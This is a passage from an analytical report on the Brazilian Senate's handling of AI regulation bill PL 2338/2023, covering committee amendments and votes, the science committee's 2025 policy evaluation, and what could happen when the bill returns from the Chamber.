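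The choice of regulator changed less than the other provisions. The April draft kept the jurists' hybrid model as a national system, the SIA, and let the executive name the coordinating authority. The government wanted the National Data Protection Authority (ANPD) in that role. Gomes was open to the idea if the ANPD became stronger, and named it to the role in June.

In December he accepted parts of amendments from Carlos Portinho and Mecias de Jesus to make clear that the ANPD regulates an economic activity directly only where no sector regulator exists. He refused to give business confederations seats in the SIA, because it exists to coordinate public bodies.

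### The December agreement

Viana hoped to vote on 3 December, but senators filed 47 amendments the day before. The agenda, Senado Federal's *Pauta da 24ª Reunião da CTIA* (2024), shows that staff added a revised text at 12:40, seven minutes before the meeting's listed start. Both government and opposition members objected to parts of the report. According to Congresso em Foco's *Comissão do Senado adia mais uma vez votação de regulação*, two points were in dispute, and Gomes gave both sides 48 hours to respond.

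The lists of accepted amendments for 3 and 5 December differ by one entry, no. 157 from Marcos Rogério, which added an article barring interpretations of the law that restrict freedom of expression. The 3 December list already included the amendment removing internet platforms, so the opposition had probably secured that change before the final 48 hours. Gomes may also have changed wording outside the numbered amendments.

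Each side could accept the result because the right had removed the provisions it saw as a threat to speech, while the government kept a binding law and its preferred coordinator. Viana, who had spoken to the senators one by one, admitted that the report might not be everyone's ideal. Gomes thanked Febraban, the São Paulo industry federation Fiesp, the cultural sector and the CDR for their support, and said the CNI had indicated that it agreed with the text. Gomes was the bill's rapporteur, so his account is weaker evidence of the CNI's position than a statement from the CNI would be.

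The committee approved the report by symbolic vote on 5 December, according to Congresso em Foco's *Comissão sobre inteligência artificial aprova regulamentação* (2024), so there is no list of who voted for it.

### How many amendments succeeded

Senators filed 198 amendments in the committee and withdrew four, which left 194. The official result lists 27 as accepted and 58 as accepted in part, but amendment 183 appears on both lists. Gomes therefore accepted 84 amendments (43%) at least in part and rejected the other 110.

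No. 183 is Izalci Lucas's amendment on internet platforms. Gomes described it as accepted when he went through the amendments, which would make the totals 27 in full and 57 in part. However, he also described no. 165 as accepted, and the official result lists it as accepted only in part.

Vieira wrote eight of the 27 amendments on the accepted list, twice as many as any other senator. The count is a poor measure of influence, since one of Vieira's eight only renumbered articles, while amendment no. 183 helped take the platforms off the high-risk list.

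### The floor vote

Randolfe Rodrigues and Rogério Carvalho had prepared requests for urgency, and the floor approved them a few hours after the committee's vote. Senators then asked for more time to read the text, according to Congresso em Foco's *Senado deixa votação de projeto que regulamenta inteligência artificial para próxima semana* (2024), and the Senate postponed the floor vote to 10 December.

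By then senators had filed another 45 amendments, 30 of them from Esperidião Amin, who withdrew 14. Gomes recommended rejecting the remaining 31. The PL, the PT and the Progressistas had each asked for a separate vote on one amendment, which could have reopened the agreement, but all three withdrew their requests before the vote. The Senate then approved the committee's substitute with one wording change, in article 44.

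The log records four senators voting against: Cleitinho, Eduardo Girão, Magno Malta and Hamilton Mourão, who later became the CCT's vice-chair. None of them had sat on the CTIA. The log does not include a total for the votes in favour.

### What the approved text requires

The bill bans some uses of AI outright. They include weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention and systems that predict crimes, according to Vilela, as well as systems meant to produce child sexual abuse material. For other uses, Gomes's reports describe these main rules:

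- People affected by high-risk systems have specific rights, and these systems are subject to algorithmic impact assessments, which examine their possible effects on people.
- Developers of general-purpose and generative AI that poses systemic risk must provide technical documentation and instructions that other companies can understand.
- AI-generated content must carry identifying marks.
- Companies must report serious incidents, and regulators can impose penalties.
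- The law does not apply to private, non-commercial use by individuals, or to research and development before a product reaches the market, except for tests in real conditions.
- Small companies and startups get lighter rules.

The text also requires the SIA to periodically study whether the law needs updating and to publish its opinions. Gomes added this requirement in December, partly in response to Senator Nelsinho Trad's proposal to regulate interactive AI, which Gomes thought needed more study first.

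## What the science committee did on AI, and what happens if the bill returns

In 2023 and 2024 the CCT examined neither PL 21/2020 nor PL 2338/2023, both of which went to the CTIA in August 2023. After that, a CCT hearing on AI could have affected the text only if a senator raised its points in the CTIA.

The CCT's best-documented work on AI is its 2025 evaluation of the federal government's AI policy. Marcos Pontes argued for the evaluation in two written requests, which the Senate attached to the agenda for 22 October 2025. In them, he mentions the Senate's approval of PL 2338/2023 and the government's programmes, but no earlier CCT hearing on AI.

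### The 2025 policy evaluation

Under Article 96-B of the Senate's internal rules, each committee evaluates government policies in its field once a year. Pontes proposed AI as the subject on 6 March 2025, eleven days before the Senate sent PL 2338/2023 to the Chamber. The CCT agreed on 9 July and adopted a work plan of public hearings followed by a final report.

The evaluation covered two government documents. The 2021 Brazilian AI Strategy (EBIA) sets guidelines on ethics, research and training. Pontes was science minister when the government launched it, so he was partly asking the committee to evaluate his own work. The 2024 Brazilian AI Plan (PBIA) promises R$23 billion over four years. Its projects include a language model in Portuguese and an upgrade to make the Santos Dumont supercomputer one of the world's five largest.

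At the first hearing, on 8 October, CCT chair Flávio Arns said the committee would identify the main initiatives in both documents, compare the intended results with those achieved so far, and check how well the initiatives matched the objectives of PL 2338/2023, according to the Senado Federal transcript. The CCT was therefore judging government policy against a bill it could not change at the time. Pontes acknowledged in his August request that Congress had not finished with the bill, but he argued that the government's initiatives already amounted to a policy in practice.

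The first hearing was about EBIA. Eight invited speakers had ten minutes each. Four of them had already testified before the CTIA: the medical professor Edson Amaro Júnior, the computer scientist André de Carvalho, Rony Vainzof of Fiesp, and Fabrício da Mota Alves, who had helped write the jurists' draft. The others came from the science ministry, the public security secretariat, the data protection agency ANPD and the government research institute Ipea.

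Hugo Valadares Siqueira, a director at the science ministry, explained why there were two documents. The ministry began updating EBIA in 2023, after ChatGPT had transformed the field, but President Lula then asked for a plan with targets and funding. Officials wrote the PBIA in what Valadares called record time and delivered it in August 2024. Fourteen months later, he said, they had already found that some things they had treated as certain were wrong.

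The plan has just over 80 actions. Valadares said 74% of those the ministry had listed were under way after the first year, but an action can be under way without having produced anything, and the figure comes from the ministry that coordinates the plan. Most of the money comes through two public lenders, BNDES and Finep, much of it as cheap loans.

The second hearing, on 22 October, was about the PBIA. The agenda lists eight confirmed guests, including the acting science minister, officials from the health, education and agriculture ministries, and a BNDES manager. All eight worked for the federal government or for organisations close to it, such as the small-business service Sebrae. They were well placed to describe the programmes, but the list included nobody from a company or union, and no independent researcher, who might have challenged their account. The finance ministry had declined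 to attend, and Finep had not yet replied.

The hearings were meant to supply material for the final report. Recommendations in such a report do not bind the government or the Chamber, and they cannot change a bill that the Senate has already passed.

### Votes on AI measures in 2026

The CCT has since voted on narrower AI proposals. On 1 July 2026 it backed a draft resolution, PRS 38/2025, to create a parliamentary front on AI, data protection and digital security, according to Senado Notícias' *Inteligência artificial* (2026). Six days later, Senado Notícias' *Senado vai celebrar Dia da Proteção de Dados e terá frente parlamentar* (2026) announced that the Senate would have the front. A front can organise debates and press for legislation, but unlike a committee, it does not issue formal opinions on bills.

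On 4 November the committee approved PL 1297/2026, a bill by Senator Jader Barbalho on the use of AI, sensors and drones to protect the environment. *Avança projeto que prevê uso de IA e drones na proteção ambiental* (Senado Notícias, 2026) reports that the bill would create a national digital system to gather environmental information, track wildlife and identify risks of fire and deforestation. The bill would limit the use of data and require human supervision of decisions with legal effects. The technology would not replace environmental licensing or impact assessments.

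The committee approved a substitute by Esperidião Amin, and the bill now goes to the environment committee. Amin had filed most of the floor amendments to PL 2338/2023, the general AI bill, in December 2024. The substitute's human supervision rule resembles the jurists' proposal to involve a person in significant automated decisions, so the CCT is already approving rules for one field on a question that the general bill is meant to settle for every field. If both bills become law, regulators will have to work out how the two sets of rules fit together.

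More AI bills are coming. In October, Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026) mentioned PL 750/2026, on using AI to monitor men who attack women, and PL 846/2026, on how public bodies govern their use of AI. PL 846/2026 would fit the CCT's mandate well.

### Telling the two committees apart

| | CCT | CTIA |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Article 104-C of the internal rules | Request no. 722/2023, which the floor approved |
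| Lifespan | Permanent, in its present form since June 2023 | 15 August 2023 to 17 December 2024 |
| General AI bills held | PL 5691/2019 and probably PL 5051/2019, but neither main bill | Up to ten, including both main bills |
| Hearings on PL 2338/2023 | None | 14 |
| Power over the text | None without a referral | Could propose a new text to the floor |
| Result | Policy evaluation in 2025, votes on narrower measures in 2026 | Amendment no. 199, which the Senate passed |

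The Senate's logs for PL 2338/2023 and for the request that created the CTIA both contain the mistaken label "199-CCT" for the CTIA's substitute. The label comes from almost the same entry of 5 December 2024 in both logs, so one does not independently confirm the other. Elsewhere in that entry, the opinion is called the "Parecer da CTIA", and the numbers of the two requests for urgency include "CTIA".

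The label "CCT" on a CTIA document is sometimes correct. For example, in Senado Federal's *Pauta da 20ª Reunião da CTIA* (2024), the entry for PL 5691/2019 links to a "Relatório Legislativo (CCT)", presumably Rogério Carvalho's report of April 2022, which the CCT never voted on.

People who follow the subject closely also mix up the two committees. At the October 2025 hearing, Valadares told the CCT that PL 2338/2023 had passed through "this committee". Carlos Viana's name on a document does little to identify the committee, because he chaired both while the CTIA existed. A document about PL 2338/2023 that lists Eduardo Gomes as committee rapporteur is the CTIA's.

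The Senate's news service often shortens the CCT's name to "Comissão de Ciência, Tecnologia e Inovação", which is the exact name of the Chamber's science committee. Gazeta Digital's *Comissão aprova regra sobre uso de dados por inteligência artificial* reports that the Chamber's committee approved PL 6706/25, which applies data protection rules to the data that AI systems use. The rapporteur is again the best clue to which committee is meant, because Duda Ramos, who wrote the substitute, is a deputy, and only senators report on bills in the CCT.

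### The Chamber's review since March 2025

The Chamber received PL 2338/2023 in March 2025 and then gave it to a special committee, a temporary body much like the CTIA. The rapporteur is Aguinaldo Ribeiro, a Progressistas (PP) deputy from Paraíba.

In early June 2026 Hugo Motta, the Chamber's president, said he would work for a vote in the special committee by 9 June and on the floor by the end of the month, according to PB Agora's *Hugo prevê votar regulamentação da IA até o final de junho* (2026). On 9 June he ruled out a vote that week.

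Lins (2026), in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, gives three reasons for the delay. Ribeiro had not finished his report. Overdue urgent bills, which had to be voted on first, were also blocking the Chamber's agenda. Motta also wanted to talk to the Senate, because any changes by the Chamber would send the bill back there.

By mid-July Congress had postponed the vote until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). Companies still had no general AI law to follow, but they had to obey the electoral court's strict rules for the 2026 campaign. Ribeiro was still the rapporteur in late August, according to PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026). On 1 October the bill was under discussion with 37 other proposals attached,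 so Ribeiro has plenty to draw on if he changes the text.

The elections did not break the deadlock. In *Após agro, Bíblia e bala, Congresso ganha a bancada das big techs*, a column of 23 November, Leitão (2026) describes the bill as stalled and blames deputies aligned with the big technology companies. Leitão says they aim to delay the vote as long as possible and, if they can no longer prevent it, to weaken the text and leave the difficult subjects to later regulation.

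This is plausible, but most of Leitão's evidence concerns another bill, PL 4675/2025, on competition in digital markets. The column describes deputy Nikolas Ferreira celebrating its removal from the agenda and industry associations lobbying against it. Ten days later, Vilanova (2026), in *Câmara aprova PL que permite regulação das big techs no Brasil*, reported that the Chamber had passed a bill on competition among large platforms, apparently the same one. If so, the group could delay this bill but not stop it.

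The Chamber's special committees close no later than the end of the legislature, on 31 January 2027. If the committee on this bill has not finished by then, the next Chamber will need a new committee or will have to take the bill straight to the floor. The bill would remain pending, because the Chamber does not archive bills from the Senate when a legislature ends.

### What the Senate could still change

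Article 65 of the Constitution gives the Chamber, as the reviewing house, three options. If the Chamber passes the Senate's text unchanged, the bill goes to the president of the Republic to sign or veto, and no Senate committee considers it again. If the Chamber rejects the bill, it is archived. If the Chamber amends it, the bill returns to the Senate.

The same rule applies when the Senate changes a bill from the Chamber. It did so with an apprenticeship bill on 2 December 2026, and Senado Notícias' *Modificado no Senado, Estatuto do Aprendiz volta para a Câmara* (2026) reports that the bill went back to the deputies.

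When a bill returns to the Senate, senators decide only on the Chamber's changes. Articles 285 to 287 of the internal rules set out how:

- Senators cannot amend the Chamber's amendments.
- They normally vote on all the amendments together. They vote in groups if a committee recommends accepting some and rejecting others, and the floor can also agree to vote on one separately.
- If the Chamber sends back a complete substitute, the Senate treats it as a series of amendments and votes on it provision by provision, unless the floor decides to group them.
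- Senators can accept part of an amendment only if its wording can stand when divided.

For example, the Senate's text would require AI developers to pay rights holders (Caldero 2026, *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright*). If the Chamber deleted that duty, senators could restore it by rejecting the deletion. If the Chamber replaced it with a weaker duty, senators could choose either version but could not write a compromise. They also could not amend an article that the Chamber had not changed, even if AI had changed a great deal since 2024. After these votes, the bill would go to the president, not back to the Chamber.

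These limits help explain why Motta wanted to talk to the Senate first. The Senate can reject the Chamber's changes, but no one can add new wording after the bill leaves the Chamber, so the two houses have to agree on any compromise before the deputies vote.

### Which committee could receive it

The CTIA cannot take the bill back, because the Senate's president declared the committee's purpose fulfilled and closed it on 17 December 2024. No standing committee automatically took over its work, so a returned bill would need a new referral.

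If the bill returns after January 2027, different people will handle it. Voters chose two senators per state in October 2026, or two-thirds of the Senate. The new Senate will elect its president in February 2027, and the parties will redistribute committee seats. Arns's term as CCT chair will be over.

The CCT has a good claim to review the bill if it returns, because its mandate covers the regulation and ethics of informatics. It also has experience comparing federal programmes with the bill, from its 2025 evaluation. If its opinion supported some of the Chamber's amendments and opposed others, the floor would vote on them in groups based on the committees' opinions.

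The CCDD could claim the bill as digital law, as the Senate moved PL 5691/2019 from the CCT to the CCDD in June 2023. The CCDD would be the more natural choice if most of the Chamber's changes concerned internet platforms or freedom of expression, while changes to research incentives or intellectual property would favour the CCT.

The president could also send the bill to both committees and then to the constitution and justice committee. This would respect each committee's claim to review it, but would recreate the slow sequence of reviews that the CTIA avoided. A second temporary committee could avoid that sequence again, but it would make less sense than in 2023 because the Senate would be choosing between two finished texts rather than combining several bills into one.

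**The floor** is probably the most likely destination. If Motta gets the agreement he wants, the leaders of both houses will have settled the main disputes before the bill arrives and will have little reason to allow another long committee stage. Under urgency procedure, a floor rapporteur can give an opinion in place of the committees, as Gomes did when the Senate split the CCT in 2023.

A senator could still ask for the CCT to review the bill, but neither of Rodrigo Cunha's two requests for the earlier bills was voted on.
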